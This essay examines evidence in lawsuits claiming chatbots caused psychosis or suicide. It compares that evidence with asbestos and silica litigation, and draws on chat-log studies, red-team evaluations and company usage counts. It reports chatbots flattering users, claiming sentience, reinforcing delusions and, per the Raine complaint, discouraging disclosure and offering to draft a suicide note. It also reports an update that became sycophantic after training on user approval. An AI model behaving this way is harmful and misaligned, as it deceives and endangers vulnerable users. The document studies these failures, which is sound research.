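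The name "AI psychosis" matters more in court, because a diagnosis is useful there only if a second doctor could find it wrong. Judge Jack could check the silica reports against agreed criteria, but "AI psychosis" has none, so an expert who diagnoses it from a handful of messages has broken no rule, and an auditor would have nothing to check the diagnosis against. The label also assumes specific causation, because a jury that hears a doctor diagnose "AI psychosis" has in effect heard that AI caused it. The term in the first ChatGPT plaintiffs' petition, "AI-related delusional disorder," has the same problem. If a settlement ever paid by diagnosis, such a label could become as valuable to claimants as a 20 percent leak was in the diet-drug cases, even though there would be no measurement to dispute.

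Plaintiffs don't need the label. Shah and Morrin diagnosed their patient by existing criteria and discussed the chatbot separately. Joe Simpson, a forensic psychiatrist who took part in the discussion with Frances and colleagues, expects diagnosis in these suits to be fairly straightforward and causation to be harder. He is too optimistic about diagnosing people who died without seeing a psychiatrist.

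### Who made the diagnosis, and when

Doctors diagnosed the silica plaintiffs for lawyers who had already chosen the disease. The diagnoses of the Vanderbilt patients and those in the published cases are much better evidence of illness, because clinicians made them in the course of treatment. The Human Line Project accounts are weaker evidence, since only 55 of the 185 mentioned that a health professional had seen the person. The project's form for relatives and friends had no question about lawyers. It opened in the same month that Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, so some people wrote in before most of the lawsuits were filed and others after reading about them.

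Even a doctor's notes from before the plaintiff called a lawyer can prove only part of a claim. Suppose a hospital admits a man in June and he contacts a law firm in November. A June note that he had stopped sleeping and kept talking about a discovery he had made with ChatGPT would show that he was ill, and that the chatbot was part of his story before he had any reason to sue. It would not show that the chatbot made him ill. Notes from before he began using the chatbot heavily could show whether he was already ill.

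A June note that described the delusions but not the chatbot would help him less, though the omission should not count heavily against him. The Danish patient mentioned ChatGPT when he reached the hospital, and the staff did not pursue it. Au Yeung and colleagues want doctors to ask routinely about chatbot use, as they do about drugs. If hospitals do this, more notes will mention chatbots even if no more people are falling ill.

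### Early warnings and people who avoid doctors

Self-selected reports are often the first sign of a real hazard. The 1988 federal alert on silicosis was based on only ten cases. Au Yeung and colleagues want to adapt for chatbots Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which collects reports of side effects from medicines. Users and relatives began writing to Østergaard about chatbots in 2023, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, and he responded by calling for case reports from clinics. He later searched hospital records, which did not depend on those letters, and found patients with the kinds of problems the letters had led him to expect.

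A missing medical record is also less suspicious here than in most injury cases, because people with delusions often do not think they are ill. Seventy-five of the 185 accounts described a loss of insight, and 16 of the 39 hospital admissions were involuntary. Shah and Morrin's patient later wrote that he had believed he was "thinking more clearly than ever" while ignoring his family, friends and doctors. He has a medical record partly because his partner and a friend took him to the emergency department. Someone who lived alone might have only a worried text from a sister, a warning from an employer or a police report to show that the illness began before the lawsuit.

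## Records of exposure: asbestos work histories and chat logs

A plaintiff can be correctly diagnosed and still mislead a court about what caused the illness. Doctors can diagnose mesothelioma with some certainty, so the later asbestos cases were less about whether the plaintiff was ill than about whose asbestos he had breathed. Much of the evidence came from the plaintiff's memory of his work and from his lawyers' files.

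Garlock Sealing Technologies made asbestos gaskets, the flat seals between sections of pipe. A gasket released fibers only when someone cut or scraped it. To reach one, a worker usually had to knock off the insulation around the pipe. That insulation, made by other companies, gave off thick dust from a more dangerous type of asbestos, so Garlock's main defense in court was to blame the insulation makers. Between 2000 and 2005, nearly all of those still in business went bankrupt, and trusts took over the claims against them. Garlock, still solvent, settled cases for higher amounts until its insurance ran out and it filed for bankruptcy in June 2010.

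### Exposures that surfaced after the settlement

The bankruptcy court had to estimate what Garlock owed to people with mesothelioma. Judge George Hodges let the company investigate 15 closed cases in full. His *Order Estimating Aggregate Liability* (2014) found that in all 15, the plaintiffs or their lawyers had withheld evidence of exposure to other companies' products. On average, they had disclosed exposure to the products of about two bankrupt companies while suing Garlock, but had made claims over the products of about 19 other bankrupt companies.

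A former machinist on a nuclear submarine won a verdict of $9 million. His lawyers told the jury that there was no Unibestos insulation on the ship. Seven months earlier, in the bankruptcy of the company that made Unibestos, the same lawyers had certified under penalty of perjury that he had been exposed to it. A New York plaintiff denied any exposure to insulation and settled for $250,000. His lawyers then filed 23 trust claims for him, eight of them within a day.

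When a claimant leaves out other exposures, the remaining defendants look more responsible. Hodges accepted an estimate that the typical claimant blamed 36 companies or trusts: Garlock, 13 other companies still in the courts, and 22 trusts. Suppose a jury awards $1.26 million in a state where each company pays only its own share. Garlock pays $35,000 if the jury splits the award equally among all 36, but $90,000 if the jury hears about only the 14 companies still in the courts and splits it equally among them.

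The 15 cases were not a random sample, so they cannot give a rate for the roughly 20,000 mesothelioma suits against Garlock. The company also found 205 other cases in which plaintiffs' answers conflicted with their trust claims or their votes in other bankruptcies. By its count, almost half of the 161 cases in which it had paid $250,000 or more involved misrepresented exposure, even though the court had allowed only limited discovery. Expensive cases also raised the cost of settling cheaper ones, because law firms often settled them together.

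The claimants' experts used Garlock's past settlements to estimate its liability at $1 billion to $1.3 billion. Hodges adopted the company's own estimate of $125 million. The difference doesn't measure the plaintiffs' concealment alone, because Hodges also distrusted the settlements on the ground that Garlock had made many of them to avoid legal bills, not because it was at fault. It had paid an average of $75,000, far less than it cost to win a trial. Judges disagree about using past settlements this way. In May 2013 a Delaware bankruptcy court had used them to set another asbestos company's liability at $1.166 billion.

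The claimants' lawyers replied that a trust claim is weak evidence of exposure. Trusts accept placeholder claims, and they often presume exposure if someone worked at a particular site, so a person can honestly file a claim without remembering the product. Hodges agreed that the standards differ and that a plaintiff who cannot identify a product is not hiding anything. But in court, some of these plaintiffs had failed to identify products that they could identify for the trusts. Looser trust rules cannot explain a Philadelphia case in which the lawyers answered that their client had "no personal knowledge" of such exposure, six weeks after he had sworn that he regularly breathed dust from Owens Corning's pipe covering.

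Another lawyer defended filing trust claims late, saying his duty was to get his clients the most money by pursuing solvent companies first. Hodges did not rule on whether the practice was proper. In June 2014 the claimants asked him to reopen the record for new evidence, and he refused that December, according to Claims Journal (2014).

These plaintiffs had a deadly cancer, and what they said about Garlock's gaskets may have been true, but their histories were incomplete, which misled the courts. Someone suing a chatbot company could also mislead a court by not mentioning that they had used another chatbot or a drug, or had an earlier breakdown.

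### A record of every message

Asbestos workers had to remember products they had handled 30 or 40 years earlier, and few could say how much dust they had breathed. A chat log can preserve the exposure word for word, with the time and length of each conversation. The defendant may also have a copy, whereas in many asbestos cases the plaintiffs' lawyers controlled the evidence of exposure.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes logs from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. Some answered an online survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and others came through the Human Line Project. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, so the study cannot be used to estimate how often heavy use leads to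 delusions.

After reading samples of the logs, the team defined 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might write, such as a suicidal thought or a claim to be conscious. They had Google's AI model Gemini 3 Flash apply the codes to every message. It found delusional thinking in 15.5 percent of the users' messages. In 21.2 percent of the chatbots' messages, the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient, and in 37.5 percent it attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas.

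Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message that expressed romantic interest, whether the user or the chatbot wrote it. Affectionate replies may keep people talking, but people already attached to a chatbot may also be more likely to write such messages and stay longer.

The researchers confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help in 56.4 percent of these cases, and encouraged or assisted it in 9.9 percent. The figures for violence are less clear, because Moore and colleagues put the share of cases in which chatbots encouraged violent thoughts at 17 percent in one passage and at one-third in another.

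On a test sample of 560 messages, the AI model agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9 percent of the time. Two researchers also read every message it had flagged as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of the 81 suicide flags but only 82 of the 133 violence flags, so nearly four in ten violence flags were wrong. A lawyer or company that ran a similar tool on a plaintiff's chat log and counted the flags without checking them could badly misstate what the log contained.

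### Which side amplifies the false belief

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) uses logs from the same 19 people to examine whether the chatbots influenced the users or only echoed them. In its statistical model, each delusional message raises the odds that later messages will also be delusional, and the effect fades with each turn. The paper reports the effect in log-odds, where an increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

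| Influence | Initial strength | Half-life in turns | Average across messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The influence that remains after a given number of turns is

remaining influence = initial strength × (1/2)^(turns ÷ half-life).

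A user has a much stronger immediate influence on the chatbot than the chatbot has on the user, but the chatbot's influence lasts longer. After three turns, the user's influence falls from 5.68 to about 0.06, while the chatbot's falls from 1.25 to about 0.10. A version of the model without chatbot influence on users fitted the logs significantly worse.

The largest average influence was the chatbot's effect on its own later messages. Once a chatbot had endorsed a false idea, it tended to keep endorsing it. Engineers could test whether a chatbot recovers after a bad reply. In a lawsuit, the effect on the user matters more. The chatbots' average direct influence on users (0.38) was about the same as the users' influence on themselves (0.39). The study therefore gives some support to plaintiffs who say the chatbot contributed to their delusions, but it does not support the claim that users were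 passive.

The model also relies on the order of events. If the user's next message can be predicted better from both sides' earlier messages than from the user's alone, the chatbot may be influencing the user. But something outside the conversation could produce the same pattern. For example, a man's growing lack of sleep might drive his illness and also make his messages more extravagant, which would draw more extravagant replies. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot rule this out.

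For about a third of the user messages that the AI model labeled delusional, most human raters disagreed. The study also had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well. The researchers thought it would be unethical to provoke long delusional episodes in an experiment, which is one reason others test chatbots on simulated users.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mainly for schoolwork, and died by suicide on April 11, 2025, at age 16. *First Amended Complaint*, by his parents' lawyers Edelson, Wade-Scott and colleagues, quotes many of his conversations. In one, ChatGPT told him that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see." In another, Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan where someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT urged him not to and added, "Let's make this space the first place where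 someone actually sees you." Five days before he died, it offered to draft a suicide note. The lawyers also allege that it gave him technical information about methods, including in his last conversation with it.

The family also uses the log to measure how much Adam used ChatGPT. Edelson and colleagues say he went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April, and that messages with self-harm language increased tenfold. They link these increases to February 12, when OpenAI relaxed its rules on discussing suicide. But by their own account, Adam had mentioned suicide to ChatGPT in late 2024 and was discussing methods with it by January, so the February change cannot have started those conversations, though it may have affected how they continued.

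OpenAI responded in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused Adam Raine's death, citing a "full reading of his chat history" (Claims Journal, 2025). The company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), the company also said in its answer that Adam had told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted.

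In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI complained that the original lawsuit used "selective portions" of the chats. The company gave the transcripts to the court under seal. By December 17, the family had decided to keep only part of them sealed. Their willingness to publish most of the record makes it less likely that they relied on misleading excerpts, but OpenAI did not describe the part they wanted to keep private.

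The Washington Post analyzed account data from the family's lawyers. It counted 74 warnings against suicide and 243 mentions of one method, according to The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*. OpenAI's figure of more than 100 includes suggestions to contact trusted people, so the two counts may measure different things. Adam's father also saw messages recommending a helpline "again and again," according to a New York Times article reposted by the AI Incident Database. Both sides' evidence therefore shows that ChatGPT repeatedly told Adam to get help, and they mainly disagree about whether its other replies undid that advice.

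The totals are not enough to settle that. A mention of a method could be part of a warning or an instruction. A hundred helpline referrals could be a serious effort to help, or a routine notice after which the conversation continued unchanged. A complete log would show what ChatGPT wrote immediately after each warning, whether its replies changed after February 12, and whether Adam rejected the advice. It would also show whether the family's quotations omit anything important from the surrounding messages.

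A log could confirm that Adam wrote about years of suicidal thoughts, but a court would need medical records or testimony from people who knew him to establish whether his account was accurate. A history of suicidal thoughts makes other causes more plausible, but the company would find ChatGPT's later replies harder to defend because Adam had told the chatbot about that history.

### What a log leaves out

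Users delete chats, often for innocent reasons and long before anyone considers suing. A family that downloads a dead relative's account may get only the remaining chats, and the company may or may not have kept the deleted ones. People also use several accounts and products. A woman might use ChatGPT at work and a companion app at night, then sue only OpenAI. Even a complete ChatGPT log would omit her conversations with the companion app, much as the work histories in the Garlock cases omitted exposure to insulation.

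Logs do not always identify the model either. Moore and colleagues could not determine which model was used by nine of their 19 participants. This could matter in the San Francisco cases, because the first plaintiffs there blamed GPT-4o in particular.

A reader also can't always tell from a chat log whether the user meant what he wrote. Some of the conversations that Mehta and colleagues studied seemed to begin as role-play or fiction and gradually turn into real belief. A novelist's log could look delusional for weeks even though he was well. Someone who had already decided to sue could steer a chatbot into damaging replies. The dates would help expose this if the worst messages came after the first call to a lawyer.

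OpenAI controls the chat data and can choose passages for its defense, just as the family's lawyers chose passages for the complaint. Sealing a transcript protects a grieving family, but it also prevents outsiders from checking either side's summary. According to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), a federal judge in California ordered the release of the shooter's conversations in December 2026. OpenAI had argued that a federal privacy law protected them. The judge allowed only narrow redactions, including for tactical advice and instructions for making weapons, according to *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026).

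Chat logs leave out much of what affects a person's mental health. Users choose what to type, and they may not mention a breakup, a new medication or a parent's attempt to help. Other evidence can fill some of these gaps. Journalists had investigated and confirmed the events described in the logs of several people in Moore's study.

Even a complete log cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. If a man develops mania after a chatbot praises his ideas for three weeks, the log could look the same whether the praise caused the mania or he was becoming manic anyway.

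Adam Raine told ChatGPT about a specific step that might have led someone to intervene, and ChatGPT advised against it. If other evidence showed that he had meant to take that step and dropped the idea after reading the reply, the exchange would be stronger evidence of causation than months of sympathetic messages. A jury would still have to decide whether anyone would have noticed in time.

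## Experiments on chatbots and their users

Researchers can run experiments that change one thing and compare the results, although they cannot observe how a particular plaintiff would have fared without the chatbot. In some experiments, they send messages from a scripted or simulated troubled user to several chatbots and score the replies, which shows how each product behaves. In others, they randomly assign real people to different chatbots and measure how the people change. Only experiments on people can show how a chatbot's behavior affects them, but researchers cannot ethically try to make a volunteer psychotic or suicidal.

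### Scripted delusions

*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, September 2025) describes an early test. A clinician wrote 16 conversations of 12 turns each, in which a fictional user moves from loneliness or curiosity to a fixed delusion and then to a harmful plan. The user states the delusion and the plan openly in half of the conversations and hides them behind ordinary-sounding requests in the other half.

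The team ran all 16 conversations on eight models. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored each reply 0 if it challenged the delusion, 1 if it carried on without confirming or denying it, and 2 if it agreed or added to it. Average scores ranged from 0.26 for Claude Sonnet 4, the best, to 1.34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the worst, with GPT-5 at 0.42 and GPT-4o at 1.08. Models did worse when the user hid his intentions, and in 51 of the 128 runs the model never suggested that he seek help. The overall average was 0.91, which the paper calls a strong tendency to perpetuate delusions. That wording is a little harsh, because a bland reply that avoids the subject also scores 1.

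*Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (Shen and colleagues, JAMA Psychiatry, March 2026) tested three versions of ChatGPT in late August 2025 with 79 statements that a person with psychosis might make and 79 similar statements without psychotic content. Clinicians graded the replies. Replies to the psychotic statements had 9 times the odds of a worse rating with GPT-5 Auto, 14 times with GPT-4o, and 43 times with the free version.

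These are odds ratios, which are easy to misread. If 5 percent of replies to ordinary statements fell short (an invented figure), an odds ratio of 9 would mean that about 32 percent of replies to psychotic statements fell short, not 45 percent, and an odds ratio of 43 would mean that about 69 percent did. The 95 percent confidence intervals for GPT-5 Auto (4 to 21) and GPT-4o (6 to 37) overlap so much that the results do not clearly show the newer model was safer. OpenAI had released at least two more versions by the time the study appeared, according to Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026).

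In tests by the company Mpathic, six major models mostly avoided dangerous answers to prompts about suicide but struggled when the risk was subtle or built up slowly, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, three clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations. They faulted the chatbot for missing a sign of risk in only 1.5 percent of ratings, but in 53 percent they faulted it for not confirming whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe.

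### Longer conversations

The plaintiffs describe weeks of conversation, so later tests gave the models a long conversation to read first. For *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026), a researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that he lives in a computer simulation. Lee talked with GPT-5 Instant for 116 turns. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima and claimed to be developing consciousness.

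The team then gave this transcript to five other models as if it were their own conversation, and sent each one further messages, such as one about Lee's plan to stop taking his medication. The models also answered most of these messages after reading only the first 50 turns, and after reading none of the transcript. Human raters who did not know which model had written each reply scored 195 replies for risk, from 0 to 3.

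The original May 2024 version of GPT-4o had a risk score of 0.77 with no history, 1.50 with part of it and 2.12 with all of it. With no history it denied having emotions or consciousness, and with the full history it called itself "an emergent mind." Grok 4.1 Fast was the riskiest model overall at 1.91, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 1.60. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.26 and GPT-5.2 Instant 0.12, and both became more protective as the history grew, so a long conversation does not necessarily weaken a chatbot's safeguards. But the experiment used only one invented user and, with few exceptions, collected a single reply to each message.

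A study using real conversations had less reassuring results. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed 589 chat excerpts to a range of models, including GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies. The excerpts came from the logs of 18 of the 19 people in Moore's earlier study. The model being tested replied to each of the user's messages, and an AI judge scored the reply. The researchers then discarded that reply and continued with the original transcript, so the user never reacted to the tested model.

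GPT-4o's replies fed delusions in 50.3 percent of cases and GPT-5.4's in 15.6 percent. The replies users originally received did so in 86.2 percent, but the researchers had picked the excerpts because they contained harmful behavior, so that figure does not describe ordinary use. GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm or violence in 63.2 percent of the relevant cases, compared with 25 percent for the original replies.

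Longer chat histories made some behavior worse. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent. GPT-5.4 also reinforced delusions more often as the history grew, whereas Nicholls's team had found that GPT-5.2 Instant became safer. The transcripts may partly explain the difference. Lee's story builds to an obvious delusion that a safer model can detect, while a real log may contain long stretches that are odd but not clearly delusional.

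*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature Medicine, tested nine chatbots with simulated users who could respond to their replies. Instructed to draw out unsafe replies, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played 30 kinds of user, each combining one of five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis or depression, with one of six aims, such as getting approval for a risky plan. In 810 conversations of up to ten turns, the chatbots' concerning behavior was most common with users who showed signs of psychosis or mania.

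On a scale from 1 to 10, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score (1.02), followed by GPT-5 (3.02), and Grok 4 had the highest. A model from Claude's developer scored the conversations, which might have helped Claude. But Claude still had the lowest score, 1.9, when GPT-5 played the user and judged the replies.

Weilnhammer and colleagues also tested the effect of a single reply. They found the first reply in a conversation to score 7 or more, replaced it with a calmer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower than they did after the original reply. The effect is small, but it is direct evidence that one bad reply leads to others, which Mehta and colleagues could only infer from the order of messages in real logs. The user in the experiment was another AI model, so the result is not evidence about people.

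### Why tests of the same model disagree

GPT-5.4 was among the better models in *DelusionEval*, but it had the highest failure rate in *CAREBench* (2026), a test of risks to children. It failed 58 percent of the prompts, while GPT-5.5 failed 21.7 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 failed 7.0 percent. The prompts ranged from a teenager who would rather talk to the AI than to classmates to an adult asking how to find isolated children on a game server. An expert who calls a model safe or unsafe therefore has to name the risk as well as the version.

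Most tests also reach the model through a developer interface, which leaves out parts of the product that ordinary users see. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 conversations with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, some held through that interface and some through the ordinary chat interface, and found large differences between the interfaces. In the ordinary interface, ChatGPT-5 was less flattering and reinforced delusions less than ChatGPT-4o. Memory from earlier conversations is one likely source of such differences, and the San Francisco plaintiffs list memory among the defects they allege. Either side could fairly object if the other relied on tests of a model without it.

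The AI judges are another weak point. In the Nature Medicine study, the AI judge's scores correlated only moderately with clinicians' scores (0.49), although two clinicians agreed with each other even less (0.41). Scores also depend on the judge's instructions. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) used instructions that classed the belief that the AI is sentient as a delusion, which would label some people who are not ill as delusional.

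In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) built 2,160 scenarios from only 18 reported cases and concluded that 37 percent of the replies they scored made the situation worse. GPT-5-mini judged the replies without seeing the earlier conversation. The 37 percent figure combines results for GPT-5 and three models from other developers, so it is not a failure rate for any product that a plaintiff used.

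Good scores may also become less meaningful over time. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* warns that a fixed set of prompts becomes less useful for testing models once companies train the models on it.

### The flattering update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o much more flattering. Users posted examples of it praising foolish or dangerous plans, and the company began withdrawing the update on April 28. OpenAI admitted the replies had been "overly supportive but disingenuous."

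On May 2, OpenAI attributed the problem to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. Some of its own testers had thought the model seemed slightly off. But a trial with a small number of users had gone well, and none of the company's checks before release measured flattery.

OpenAI openly described the fault in its product, traced it to a design decision and removed it within days, which few defendants do. This helps the plaintiffs, but the dates limit how much. Adam Raine died on April 11, two weeks before the update, so it cannot have contributed to his death. Jacob Irwin's hospital stays fell between May and August, after OpenAI had withdrawn the update. He would have to show that the few days it was live contributed to his hospitalization, or that GPT-4o was also too flattering before and after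 them.

The second argument has some support. Nicholls and colleagues write that people seldom reported delusions linked to GPT-4o until about a year after its release, by which time updates had made it more flattering. They add that growing publicity might explain the increase. Their own tests of GPT-4o can't show which explanation is right, because they used the May 2024 version, which was less flattering than later ones. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026, so experts can test the version a particular plaintiff used only if OpenAI kept a copy.

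### Experiments with people

Flattery affects how people judge their own behavior. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared 11 AI models with human advisers. The models approved of users' actions 49 percent more often than the advisers did, even when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. At that rate, if people approved of 40 actions out of 100, the models would approve of about 60.

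The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. After a single exchange with a flattering AI, people were less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. An earlier version of the paper (2025) gives effect sizes for an experiment with live chats. People who talked to the flattering AI rated themselves 1.06 points more in the right (standard error 0.12) and 0.51 points less likely to make amends (0.14) than people who talked to a less flattering one. They also trusted the AI more and rated themselves 0.51 points more likely to use it again (0.13).

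That last result helps explain OpenAI's mistake in April 2025. If people like being flattered, a model trained on their approval will tend to flatter them. The experiments also support the first step in the plaintiffs' theory, that an agreeable chatbot makes people surer of themselves. But feeling sure of being right in a family quarrel is not a delusion, and nobody followed the participants for weeks to see whether any of them developed delusions.

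Evidence on loneliness and dependence is less clear. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, assigned people to type or to speak with one of two voices, and varied what they talked about. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less dependent on the chatbot. People who used it more each day were lonelier and more dependent, but the researchers had not assigned the amount of use, so lonely people may have chatted more. Everyone in the study had a chatbot, so it cannot show whether having one made people lonelier than having none.

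Chatbots can also help their users. Au Yeung and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which a chatbot significantly reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety. A defendant could use the trial to argue that chatbots are not harmful in general. A plaintiff could reply that if a well-designed chatbot can improve symptoms, a badly designed one might worsen them.

### From a bad reply to an injury

Tests of several models can help plaintiffs show that a safer design was possible. The table gives results from four of the tests that compared GPT-4o with a later OpenAI model. The later model did better in all four, although the gap in the clinicians' ratings may be due to chance.

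| Test | Measure (lower is safer) | GPT-4o | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Au Yeung and colleagues | Delusion score, 0 to 2 | 1.08 | 0.42 (GPT-5) |
| Shen and colleagues | Odds ratio for a worse rating | 14 | 9 (GPT-5 Auto) |
| Nicholls and colleagues | Risk score, 0 to 3 | 1.51 | 0.12 (GPT-5.2 Instant) |
| Moore and colleagues | Replies that fed delusions | 50.3% | 15.6% (GPT-5.4) |

GPT-4 Turbo, which came out before GPT-4o, fed delusions in only 32.3 percent of cases in *DelusionEval*. That result would make it harder for OpenAI to argue that it did not know how to build safer models in early 2025. However, GPT-4 Turbo discouraged harm in just 13.2 percent of cases, so it was not safer in every way.

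These scores don't show that a chatbot made anyone ill. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the US Supreme Court considered a similar inference from experiments to a human disease. Robert Joiner, an electrician with lung cancer, blamed PCBs, toxic chemicals found in the fluid of the transformers he worked on. His experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice developed a different kind of cancer after scientists injected them with massive doses of PCBs.

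The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the experts, holding that a judge may find "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered." It did not rule out animal studies as support for an expert's opinion. The California Supreme Court quoted the same passage in *Sargon*, so the principle also applies to the San Francisco cases.

An expert who relied on *DelusionEval* alone to say that ChatGPT made a plaintiff psychotic would leave a wider gap between the evidence and the conclusion than Joiner's experts did, because mice can get cancer but a simulated user cannot fall ill. The comparison with *Joiner* fails when the question is whether the product was defective. The mice were substitutes for Joiner, but a test of GPT-4o examines the product itself, as long as the version, memory and interface match what the plaintiff used.

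The comparison is also imperfect for the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, because their participants were human. An expert would still have to justify inferring psychosis after hundreds of conversations from overconfidence after one. But the participants received far less flattery than someone who talks to a chatbot for hours a day, whereas the mice received far more PCBs than Joiner. The company therefore could not dismiss the effect as the result of an unrealistically high dose, but the plaintiff could not assume that the effect keeps growing, since people may tire of flattery or learn to discount it.

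OpenAI may already have data from a more relevant experiment. Before releasing the April 2025 update, the company gave it to a small number of users and compared their responses with those of users who had the old version. If the records survive, plaintiffs could ask whether users with the update talked for longer, stayed up later or wrote more about grand discoveries. The trial was probably too small and too short to detect a rise in psychosis, but it tested the actual product on people using it in their ordinary lives.

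## Population data and whether chatbots can cause these harms

Tests on simulated users cannot show whether people who use chatbots fall ill more often than people who don't, and that comparison is the usual way to establish general causation. To make that comparison, researchers would follow a large group of people who had never had a psychotic illness, record how much each person used chatbots, and compare how often heavy users, light users and non-users developed one. They would also need data on sleep, drug use and earlier mental illness, because each could lead to both heavy chatbot use and psychotic illness.

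Nobody appears to have published such a study of psychosis or suicide. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, reviewed the research for Crisis Text Line, a text-message helpline. They found no studies that followed young people over time to see whether chatbots changed their risk of suicide. Au Yeung and colleagues call for long-term studies and case registries for psychosis, and note that nobody has counted the people who use chatbots intensively without harm. The available data are companies' counts of troubled users and surveys about milder problems, such as depression.

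### What the companies counted

Two months after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, the company published estimates of how many ChatGPT users showed signs of crisis. The table gives the figures from *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 0.05% (also counts suicidal thoughts and implicit signs) |
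| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Au Yeung and colleagues calculate that, with 800 million weekly users, the first two rows represent about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Some people appear in more than one row.

To get these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of what each kind of crisis looks like in a conversation, had outside clinicians review them, and searched real conversations for matches. The company warned that it had to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases, but it did not publish an error rate. Because these crises are rare, even a tiny error rate can produce more false alarms than real cases. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 of every million users are psychotic or manic in a given week. A system that detects 160 of them and wrongly flags 0.054 percent of everyone else will flag 700 people, or 0.07 percent of users,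 and more than three-quarters of those will be false alarms. The true number could also be higher than OpenAI's, since some people in crisis never mention it to a chatbot.

Even a perfect count would not measure how often ChatGPT causes harm, because some people are psychotic or suicidal in any week, and many of them now use ChatGPT. The count doesn't show who was already ill, who got worse, who got better, or how often the same things happen to people who never use a chatbot.

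The 0.013 percent figure from the Vanderbilt records is similar to OpenAI's figures only by coincidence. It is the share of mental health patients whose psychosis a chatbot seemed to worsen over more than three years, while OpenAI's figures are weekly shares of users and of messages. Bergson and colleagues, the psychiatrists who searched the records, were wrong to write that their figure "converges" with OpenAI's.

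*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures from Anthropic for its chatbot, Claude. It analyzed 1.5 million conversations collected during one week in December 2025. An AI model rated each one for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. Anthropic reports severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, or 0.08 percent. This is close to OpenAI's figure for psychosis, but it counts conversations instead of people and covers far more than delusions. For example, a reply that confirmed without caveats a worried user's self-diagnosis of a rare disease would count as severe.

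Anthropic could not observe what happened to the users, so it too measured the potential for harm rather than harm itself. It found that users who adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them still rated those conversations favorably, so a company that relied on complaints or ratings to find such users would miss many of them.

### Surveys and follow-up studies

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 20,847 people in April and May 2025. Among those who used AI at least once a day, 32.0 percent had moderate or worse depressive symptoms, compared with 25.9 percent of everyone else. After adjustment for age, income and other differences, daily users had 1.29 times the odds of such symptoms (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 1.46). The link held for personal use but not for use at work or school. The survey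 measured AI use and depression at the same time, and Perlis and colleagues say the results fit equally well with depression leading people to use AI.

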